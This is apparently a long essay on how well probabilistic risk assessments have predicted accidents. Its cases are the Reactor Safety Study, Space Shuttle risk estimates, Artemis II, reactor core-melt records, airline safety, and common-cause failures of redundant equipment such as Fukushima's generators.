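The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Many of its methods came from the Defense Department and NASA.

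Some officials doubted the study from the start. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered whether the agency dared to attempt such a study before it really knew how.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team expected most melts to kill few people or none, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity or delay its release. It calculated that someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed in an accident, and that lightning was 2,500 times more likely to kill them. That comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, and the team estimated later cancers separately. The team said its probabilities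 could be too high or too low by a factor of five. It left the judgment of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

Critics attacked the Rasmussen team's data, statistics and comparisons with other risks, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had "greatly understated" the error bounds. Lewis gave the same answer when he was asked on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure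 whether they were.

Suppose each of the three numbers in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, a factor of about seven is more typical. An analyst who assumes independence without good reason will therefore report error bars that are too narrow. Lewis and colleagues also found that the team had carried uncertainties through the calculation inconsistently and had sometimes invented incorrect statistical methods.

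Science Applications, Inc., a nuclear industry contractor, responded to the study's critics in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on earlier reviews by the electricity companies' research institute. It argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. The contractor had reasons to prefer that conclusion, but it also agreed with the critics' main charge, finding that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

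The physicist Frank von Hippel went further than the rest of the review group. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. In 1975 that limit was the 1 in 67 calculated above, and the case for lowering the estimate to 1 in 20,000 depended entirely on the trees. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes a later statement in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. The NRC kept the method, however, and now describes its approach as a combination of calculated probabilities and engineering judgment.

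### Why NASA preferred lists

NASA had helped to develop these methods and then largely gave them up, Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 1989. Early in the Apollo program, General Electric calculated for NASA that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm and ended the work.

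Apollo then made six landings in seven attempts, and every crew that left for the Moon came back. It was natural to conclude that the calculation had been worthless and that careful engineering was what mattered. In a 1985 document, NASA claimed that the record of crewed flight had led to a different philosophy from that of uncrewed programs, one based on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability.

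Leaving out probabilities was partly reasonable, because a new spacecraft has few failure records, and an engineer can redesign a bad valve without knowing whether it would fail once in 1,000 flights or once in 10,000. But managers needed probabilities to decide which items to fix first, or whether to fly at all. Suppose the Critical Items List has 1,000 entries. The same list could represent a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, if each item has a 1 in a million chance of destroying the vehicle, or about 1 in 10, if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

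NASA's own analysts later accepted this criticism. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues wrote that without numbers it was difficult to rank the Shuttle's risks and impossible to add them up. The National Research Council, which audited NASA's review of the list, also found that the written rationales mostly justified leaving a design as it was, and saw little effort to find ways to eliminate the failure.

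### Feynman's estimates

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, after hot gas leaked through the seals of a solid rocket booster, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he recorded estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

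Feynman based his estimate on the record of similar machines rather than on a fault tree. He started with a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, which showed that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. The count included many early flights of new designs, so Feynman took 1 in 50 as a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought that very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle used two solid boosters, which doubled the rate per flight.

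NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. That difference supports a somewhat lower estimate, because engineers take more care over a crewed vehicle, and anyone who estimates a risk from past cases has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. But the managers' estimate was about a thousand times lower than the engineers'. The Shuttle's own 24 successful flights did not support it either. By the rule of thumb above, they showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 8.

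Feynman made a similar estimate for the Shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously some 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. The engineers were evidently curing faults, but he thought it fair to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so this comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the faults that engineers already knew about and had not fixed. He also collected other people's estimates for the engines:

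| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers in the last row. Feynman asked why the judgments differed so much if engineering judgment could replace numbers. People whose estimates differ by a factor of several hundred can all call an engine safe, and nobody will notice the disagreement until someone asks them for a figure. Feynman himself put the whole Shuttle's chance of failure at around one in a hundred, and added that it was difficult to be more accurate.

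### What analysts cannot put in a tree

An analyst can only add up the probabilities of accident sequences that somebody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues held that no set of trees can be complete, even in principle, and that an analyst can at best give good reasons for believing that the missing branches add little to the total risk. They were not convinced by the reasons Rasmussen's team gave for treating fires and earthquakes as negligible.

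Design errors are also difficult because a failure rate describes how often a correctly designed part fails. A wrong design can make a part fail every time an unforeseen condition arises. The Shuttle's booster seals were never supposed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on several flights. NASA's analysts fitted a formula to the damage and used it to predict how deep the erosion would go. Feynman noted that some of the measured erosion was twice what the formula gave, and that the analysts did not understand why it varied from flight to flight. A probability alone would not have shown whether it was based on that formula or on a thousand tests.

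Human actions can raise or lower the chance of an accident. An operator may misread a gauge and turn off a working pump, and there is no obvious limit to the number of such mistakes. Operators also rescue plants in ways that no procedure describes. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment. The operators kept the core covered using pumps meant for other purposes. Lewis and colleagues cited Browns Ferry as an example of human adaptability, which Rasmussen's team could not quantify. That omission would make the team's estimates too pessimistic, but the team had also treated fire as a negligible cause of accidents, which would make them too optimistic. There is no good way to tell which error was larger.

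Analysts deliberately leave some hazards out of even careful modern assessments. Almost 200 people contributed to the Shuttle assessment that Hamlin and colleagues describe, but it excluded spacewalks, hazards from the cargo, and ground work such as fueling. Its total therefore covered only the modeled hazards of a typical mission, from liftoff until the wheels stopped after landing.

### Ranking risks without trusting the total

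Defenders of the method argue that its main use is to show engineers where to focus their work. The ranking of accident sequences can be right even when the estimates are too inaccurate to give a reliable total. If one sequence is estimated at 30 in a million and the power cut at 2 in a million, the former deserves attention first even if the analyst has underestimated the power cut by a factor of ten.

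Some good evidence supports this. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks of coolant, human errors and "transients" (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 involved all three.

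Ten scenarios made up about 74% of the Shuttle's calculated risk. In the 2006 assessment, debris shed during ascent ranked first, with a 1 in 250 chance per mission of destroying the vehicle. By 2009 that chance was 1 in 840 and ascent debris had fallen to third place, because NASA had reduced foam loss from the fuel tank and given crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield, or to await rescue. A list of critical items could not have shown how much those changes reduced the risk.

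Rankings also depend on the data, though. A cracked turbine wheel in one of the Shuttle's power units did not appear in the 2006 ranking. It entered the 2009 top ten because analysts had found that the earlier probabilities had no adequate basis, and they expected it to drop out again once they counted the inspections already in place. Rankings also leave out any accident sequence that nobody has thought of.

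John Honeycutt of the Artemis II team raised a related doubt in March 2026. NASA's models identify micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest single risk in human spaceflight, as they did in the 2009 Shuttle assessment, where such strikes made up 31% of the total risk. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reports that Honeycutt was skeptical because the last two disasters had begun during ascent. Two accidents are weak evidence against a model, and NASA spent years fixing their causes, which should now account for less of the risk. But he may still be right to worry. Analysts have a decent model of how often small objects hit a spacecraft, but none of how often a new rocket behaves in ways its designers did not expect, so the hazard they rank as largest may be the one they can calculate best.

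### A number for Artemis II

Honeycutt was speaking on March 12, after the readiness review for Artemis II. He and his colleague Lori Glaze declined to state the chance of losing the crew, which was a change of practice for NASA. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment* that the agency published such figures during the Shuttle era and, before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, gave a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion capsule. The 1 in 30 threshold that Spaceflight Now reported applies only to the later landing missions.

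The best argument for withholding a number is the lack of data, since the rocket had flown only once. Honeycutt said that new rockets have failed on about half of their first flights, and that programs with regular launches might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by the second or third. Artemis II came after a gap of about three and a half years, so he placed its risk between those two rates. That was the risk of the mission not going as planned. The risk of the crew dying would be lower, since they could survive many failures.

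People also misread such figures. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are 'go' for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* took Honeycutt to mean that the flight had only slightly better than even odds of going exactly to plan, although it also quoted him as saying that Artemis II was in "a much better position than that". Lewis and colleagues found that people had also misused the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study in arguments over nuclear power, and that the summary, by far the most widely read part of the study, included too little about the uncertainties.

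Still, these arguments support publishing a wide range more than they support publishing nothing. Lewis and colleagues advised against stating absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought the method could still provide bounds if analysts said plainly what they did not know. NASA could have given its highest and lowest credible figures, named the accident sequences that contributed most to the risk, and explained why the range was so wide. Outsiders could then have compared the flight with other missions and checked the reasoning.

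NASA's managers also needed some view of how large the risk was to approve the launch. Honeycutt said that the review gave people time to voice dissent and that nobody did. The lack of dissent is reassuring about the heat shield, which some outside critics still considered unsafe, but it does not show that the participants would have given similar odds. By 1986, NASA's engineers and managers had approved many flights together while their risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

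The crew flew in April and returned safely (Howell, 2026, *What comes after the moon?*). We can infer very little about the missing number from their return. A mission with a 1 in 30 chance of killing its crew brings them home 97% of the time, and one with a 1 in 300 chance does so 99.7% of the time. Near misses can be more informative because they happen more often than disasters. Victor Glover, the pilot, later described a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn (Dobrijevic, 2026, *Cabin leak suspected*). Feynman advised counting such troubles as data, since a vehicle with a substantial chance of failing will usually show some of them before it fails.

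## How well have the estimates held up?

The Space Shuttle is the best test of accident estimates in spaceflight, because it flew 135 times, lost two crews, and analysts estimated its risk throughout. Power reactors have run for far longer, but only three accidents have melted much of a core. The early estimates for both were probably too low, though the records are too short to show by exactly how much.

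### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

As the Shuttle program was ending, NASA estimated how dangerous its early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the then-current probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, to important points in the program, starting with the first launch in 1981. The results are therefore estimates of what an analyst at the time would have calculated with the knowledge of 2011.

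*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives the estimated chance of losing the crew and vehicle as 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by early 2011. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Florida Today report that gave a higher risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. That report came out in February 2011, months before NASA released the full study, as *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) pointed out at the time.

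Ejection seats may explain part of the difference. The first four crews had them, and NASA then disabled them. The published calculation accounts for the seats, so the first flight should look a little safer than the later ones. But four flights at 1 in 12 and five at 1 in 10 average about 1 in 11, or 9%, which is still short of the 11% figure. NASA probably revised the calculation before publishing it. Both figures, 8% and 11%, are far worse than almost any estimate NASA gave in the 1980s.

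The estimates made during the Shuttle program form a strange sequence. Most of those below come from a review of the Shuttle's record in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) and from a longer version they wrote later. The 1986 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

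| Year | Chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgment |
| 1983 | about 1 in 35 | R. K. Weatherwax, using more failure data |
| 1986, after Challenger | 1 in 78 | Science Applications International Corporation |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Unpublished NASA analysis |
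| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Full PRA by Hamlin and colleagues |

John Shannon, the Shuttle program manager, said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. That is a little generous to NASA, since Weatherwax came within a factor of four in 1983 by looking at how often similar machines had failed. Estimates of the risk then fell in the 1990s, and Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* gives 1 in 145 as NASA's stated risk when it lost Columbia in 2003.

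Hamlin and colleagues gave a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 around their 2009 figure. By then the Shuttle program had lost two vehicles in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, which falls within that range. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate was only for the Shuttle as it flew in 2009, while the record includes the earlier, more dangerous versions.

### Improvement in steps

The Shuttle's risk changed in steps, without the steady reliability growth that engineers usually expect as people gain experience with a system and remove its faults. Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the faults that contributed most to it. The redesign after Challenger then cut the risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

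Some changes to the shuttle increased its risk. In the late 1990s, to comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank. More foam began to hit the vehicle during launch, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%. A follow-up paper, also called *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists other increases, including one from disabling the ejection seats and another that was an unintended result of an engine upgrade. The decade's most optimistic estimate, 1 in 234, dates from 1998, about when the foam problem was getting worse.

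The risk from foam also proved hard to estimate, even after it was well known. After Columbia, NASA grounded the fleet for more than two years and concentrated on the foam problem. On the next flight, in 2005, a large piece came off a part of the tank called the PAL ramp but missed the vehicle. SpaceNews (2005) reported that foam loss from the ramp was not among the top risks NASA had expected. Wayne Hale, a senior Shuttle manager, said NASA had wrongly thought it understood how foam came loose.

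Hamlin's figures have a weakness too, because the analysts already knew which faults had destroyed two Shuttles. A risk of 1 in 10 over 25 flights implies 2.5 lost vehicles on average, and NASA lost one. The chance of losing no more than one at that rate is about 27%, so the record is compatible with Hamlin's estimate. It is also compatible with a true risk of 1 in 25, which is still 40 times the upper figure of 1 in 1,000 given by the most optimistic official contractor.

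### How much does an assessment miss?

Benjamin and colleagues used Hamlin's work to estimate how much a good risk assessment would have underestimated the danger if NASA had done one before the accidents. They kept Hamlin's full list of accident scenarios but replaced the risks of two, booster failure and debris strikes during ascent, with the much lower values calculated for the improved Shuttle. The new total represents what a careful analyst might have reported without the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. The true risk was about five times that total just before the 25th flight and about three times before the 87th. If Hamlin's figure for the 25th flight was 1 in 10, for example, the analyst would have reported about 1 in 50.

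Risk missing from an estimate is called "unknown and underappreciated" risk. In the Shuttle's case it was underappreciated, because engineers already knew that cold could make the booster seals fail and that foam could damage the vehicle, but they underestimated both dangers.

The factor of five depends on debatable assumptions. An analyst in 1985 with access to the records of damaged seals might have given booster failure a high probability, which would have made the shortfall smaller. But the method also counts only dangers that later killed a crew. It therefore excludes a timing error described by Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software. The error had a 1 in 6 chance of occurring on a launch attempt in June 1984 and disrupting the command to release the boosters. No one knew about it at the time, but the launch stopped six seconds before liftoff for another reason, and engineers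 found and fixed the error before the next attempt.

Human error may account for much of what the assessments missed. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than 50 failures and incidents and traced most of them to things people had done or neglected, such as insufficient testing, rather than to parts wearing out. They designed a scoring method based on such causes, which predicted a failure rate of 4.46% for a version of the Titan IV rocket. The actual rate was 6.67%, or 1 in 15. The match is weak evidence for the method if the rocket flew only 15 times, because one more failure would have doubled the actual rate.

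Uncrewed rockets provide many more failures to study. Benjamin and colleagues compared 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of each system's first five launches failed, on average, compared with about 7% of all launches. The Russian Soyuz and Molniya rockets made up more than 40% of the launches, but leaving them out raises the overall failure rate only to about 8%, so they do not explain the improvement.

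For the Atlas, Delta and Soyuz families and the Shuttle, the total risk halved in about 40 flights. The curves they drew have the form

risk after x flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018x)

and they used the same 0.018 for all four. Separate fits to four such different vehicles would hardly have agreed so exactly, so the common rate is better read as a rough summary than as a law. It also fits poorly with Hamlin's finding. By this formula, the Shuttle's risk should have fallen by a third between the first flight and Challenger, whereas Hamlin found almost no improvement.

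The conflict probably arises because engineers learn more from failures than from successful flights. The early Atlas failed ten times in 19 launches, and its builders could trace and fix a fault every few weeks or months. The Shuttle flew 24 times before a failure forced NASA to redesign the boosters. Benjamin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, saying that risk fell because engineers removed each hidden fault as soon as its cause became clear. Crewed vehicles cannot improve in the same way because nobody is willing to let them fail that often.

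They propose that designers add a margin for the missing risk, as designers already do for a spacecraft's cost and weight. For a program like the Shuttle, with new technology, tight schedules and hierarchical management, designers should assume that the missing risk is about four times the calculated risk, which makes the total risk five times the calculated figure. To meet a threshold of 1 in 200, the calculated risk would therefore have to be 1 in 1,000. The margin reaches zero only after at least 125 flights, and only if the failure rate has leveled off. For extreme cases such as the early Soyuz, they suggest a margin of up to nine times the calculated risk.

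A margin seems wise, but the multiple of four is not a measured constant. Benjamin and colleagues support it with data on military and electrical equipment. They divide those figures by two to separate the effect of hidden faults from that of ordinary technical progress, but they took that divisor from the Shuttle, so the sources are less independent than they look. Analysts also overestimate risk at times. General Electric's early calculation for Apollo was far too pessimistic.

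### How little a clean record proves

People often answer a worrying estimate by pointing to a record without accidents. If each flight has a chance p of disaster, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% produces the 3-in-n rule of thumb for the largest risk that such a record leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger could not rule out even a 1 in 9 risk per flight, because a vehicle with that risk would complete 24 flights safely about 6% of the time. With a 1 in 12 risk, it would do so about 12% of the time.

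The same rule shows how long a perfect record must be to support the targets that regulators and NASA have set. NASA's threshold for commercial crews is 1 in 200, or 1 in 270 when the agency counts precautions such as inspecting the capsule in orbit.

| Claim | Clean record needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of crew below 1 in 270 per mission | 810 flights | Fewer than 400 crewed orbital flights since 1961 |
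| Core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years | About 21,000 worldwide so far |
| Airliner failure condition below 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion hours | Over 30 years of flying by all the world's airlines |

These figures assume that every trial is alike, which is no longer true after a redesign. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. Based on those flights alone, the upper limit on the risk of loss is 1 in 7 per flight. Hamlin's estimate of 1 in 90 for the last missions therefore comes almost entirely from the model.

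A flight can have faults even if everyone survives. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists faults in the boosters' gas seals on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. A count of disasters would have missed all of them. Near misses cannot replace a record of accidents, because an analyst still has to guess how often a damaged seal leads to a lost vehicle. But faults this frequent were surely enough to justify investigating the risk.

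### Core melts

Rasmussen's team estimated in 1975 that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with melted cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one in about 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the estimate. They note that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or one in 2,000, and conclude that the real risk in 1975 was four to ten times what Rasmussen's team had estimated.

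The factor of ten comes from a poorly chosen period. A count that stops just after an accident will nearly always make the safety record look bad. Between Chernobyl and Fukushima, reactors ran for roughly 10,000 reactor-years without a core melt, and an equally selective analyst could use those years to argue that the danger had gone.

A little over 400 reactors have run in most years since 2012, which brings the total to about 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026. The answer now depends on what one counts:

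| Count | Number | Average rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 |
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1,800 |
| Accidents, United States only | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |

The intervals are wide because they are based on only three accidents. If Rasmussen's figure had been exactly right, there would still have been a 9% chance of three or more accidents by now. The record suggests that the estimate was too low but does not prove it.

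Counting melted cores instead of events makes the estimate look worse. Fuel melted in three reactors at Fukushima, although Benjamin and colleagues describe the damage as affecting two reactors and a spent fuel pool, and count it as one event. Melted cores are the more natural unit for judging an estimate stated per reactor. But one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the five melted cores are not independent trials, and the interval in the table is too narrow. Some fuel also melted in smaller accidents at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including these would double the number of accidents.

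Rasmussen's team had also studied two American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with different physics and no comparable containment building, so the accident is weak evidence against their calculation. It still counts toward the rate at which reactors of all kinds actually melt down.

Benjamin and colleagues sort the accidents by whether the study had foreseen them. They class Fukushima as a known risk, and Three Mile Island as one the study missed because it did not account for misleading control room instruments. Yet the study had also given a high ranking to the kinds of trouble that led to Three Mile Island. The same accident can be counted as evidence that the study identified the right dangers and that it misjudged their probabilities. With only three accidents, reclassifying one greatly changes the result.

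### The human cost so far

The Shuttle's two accidents killed 14 people in 135 flights, or about one death for every ten flights. Three workers also died on the ground in March 1981 after entering a compartment full of nitrogen, according to Johnson, and a risk assessment that starts at liftoff would leave them out. The Soviet Union lost four cosmonauts on two Soyuz flights, in 1967 and 1971. Russia and the Soviet Union have since launched more than 140 crewed Soyuz flights without a death. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the risk of a fatal accident at about 1 in 48 per flight, so this record cannot by itself show that the Soyuz is safer than the Shuttle was on average. Aerospace America reports that only one person has died aboard a commercial space vehicle, the test pilot Michael Alsbury in 2014, but few commercial flights have carried people so far.

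Nuclear power looks much better, at least when measured by deaths. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, published by Our World in Data, compares sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity 100,000 Americans use in a year across homes, workplaces and industry.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
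| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Nearly all of the hydropower figure comes from one accident, the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed perhaps 171,000 people. Someone making the same table in 1974 would have ranked hydropower among the safest sources and had no sign that the figure was about to rise steeply.

The nuclear figure depends on Chernobyl's death toll, which is still disputed. About 30 people died within a few months, most of them from acute radiation sickness. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three worst affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. The same year, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner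 put the worldwide total at 30,000 to 60,000.

These researchers mostly disagree about whom to count. Tiny doses spread over hundreds of millions of people cause thousands of deaths under the linear no-threshold model, but none if very small doses are harmless. The extra cancers would be too few to detect in health records. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 4,000 deaths come to 0.04 per terawatt-hour and 60,000 come to 0.6. Even the higher rate is about 40 times lower than coal's, but how nuclear ranks against wind and solar depends on which estimate is used. Coal's toll also comes largely from statistical models of pollution, so a critic who dismisses every modeled death from Chernobyl should treat coal's modeled deaths the same way.

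Airliners have the strongest record. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. The Shuttle lost a crew about once in 68 flights, some 86,000 times as often. But one year's figures can mislead. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 241 people on board, almost as many as died on all flights in 2024. The long-term trend is clearer. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, found that passengers' risk of death fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

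### Why airliners became so safe

Regulators set their target for catastrophic failures over a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can test a new airliner for even a small fraction of that time. Yet airliners have turned out to be about as safe as the regulators say. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that the tests and calculations cannot account for this accuracy, because they depend on too many judgments about which conditions matter and which failures are independent.

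Downer's explanation is that manufacturers rely on experience with earlier aircraft. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, and when one crashes, investigators look for the cause and the whole industry changes its designs or procedures. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so lessons from one airliner still apply to the next. Military aircraft, for example, had used composite materials for decades before Boeing built most of an airliner's fuselage from them. Downer argues that aviation needs both the many flights and the slow change. If designs changed quickly, even many flights would give engineers data mostly about aircraft they no longer build.

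An airliner that is new and rare, as Concorde was, makes too few flights for a clean record to show that it is as safe as ordinary jets. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and for 24 years no passenger died. Then a Concorde crashed outside Paris in July 2000. The whole fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so that single accident gave Concorde a worse fatal accident rate than ordinary jets.

Boeing's 737 MAX is harder to explain with Downer's theory. It was a cautious update of an aircraft with a very long history, yet two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes involved new software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. This arguably supports his theory, since the danger lay in the part without a history. But the old parts' good record also made it easier to give the new part too little attention.

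Downer probably underrates analysis. Aviation's calculations and experience improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate, and engineers often need a fault tree to see which past failures matter to a new design. His argument is stronger for technologies that lack aviation's history. France has built 34 reactors to a similar 900-megawatt design, an unusually large number. Even if all of them ran continuously, they would need almost 900 years without an accident to show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

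Core melts are too rare to test the estimates well, and reactor operators have partly made up for this by studying smaller events. American reactors averaged several unplanned shutdowns a year each around 1980 and now average fewer than one. The United States has not had a core melt since Three Mile Island, but about 4,600 reactor-years without one show only that the rate is probably below one per 1,500 reactor-years. Fewer shutdowns should mean fewer chances for an accident to begin, but shutdown rates are less informative about floods and earthquakes, which can cause an accident without any warning in daily operation.

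Some spacecraft can also benefit from experience gained on uncrewed flights. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket carries crews only a few times a year, but it has made more than 500 flights, mostly with satellites, and the company has been able to find faults when nobody was aboard. By contrast, the rocket that took the Artemis II crew towards the Moon in April 2026 had flown once before. Even under the optimistic rule that risk halves every 40 flights, at one flight a year its risk would not halve until the 2060s, whereas airlines make 40 flights about every 30 seconds.

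## When does redundancy make a system safer?

Builders of rockets and reactors cannot collect millions of flights' worth of experience, but they can install spares. If a cooling pump fails 1 time in 1,000 when it is needed, and an identical pump stands ready beside it, both should fail together 1 time in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Buying a second pump is much cheaper than developing one that is a thousand times more reliable. But multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the pumps fail independently. When a shared cause makes several redundant parts fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

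### The arithmetic of shared failures

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. Let p be the chance that one unit fails, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures whose cause also stops every other unit. For n units:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared failures and the second covers units that happen to fail separately. With p at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

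| Pumps | All failures independent | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

If 10% of failures are shared (β = 10%), two pumps fail together about a hundred times more often than expected from multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Adding a third pump lowers the probability of total failure by less than 1%, because extra pumps cannot bring it below βp, the probability of a shared failure. But reducing β from 10% to 1% makes the two pumps about nine times less likely to fail together.

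β is hard to estimate. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, designers score a system on factors such as how well its parts are separated, then use the score to assign a β between 0.5% and 10%. The scoring relies mostly on informed judgment, since few systems have a long record of joint failures. The value of β matters a good deal, though. In the earlier fault tree, each of the two diesel generators failed 3 times in 100, and a shared cause stopped both once in 10,000, which is a β of about 0.3%. With a β of 10%, emergency power would fail nearly four times as often as the tree's figures imply.

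### Fukushima's generators

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had 13 emergency diesel generators for six reactors. On the afternoon of March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, but the earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The generators started and powered the cooling systems, as designed.

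About 50 minutes later a tsunami came over the seawall. The plant's owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 meters, but the water around Reactors 1 to 4 reached about 14 meters above sea level. It flooded the basements that housed most of the generators. Two generators of a different, air-cooled type survived above the water in another building, but they were useless because the flood had ruined the switchgear that distributed their power. Water also disabled the batteries at Reactors 1 and 2.

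Without cooling, decay heat melted fuel in Reactor 1 that evening, in Reactor 3 on March 13 and in Reactor 2 on March 14. One air-cooled generator on higher ground beside Reactor 6 kept working, and operators used it to cool Reactors 5 and 6.

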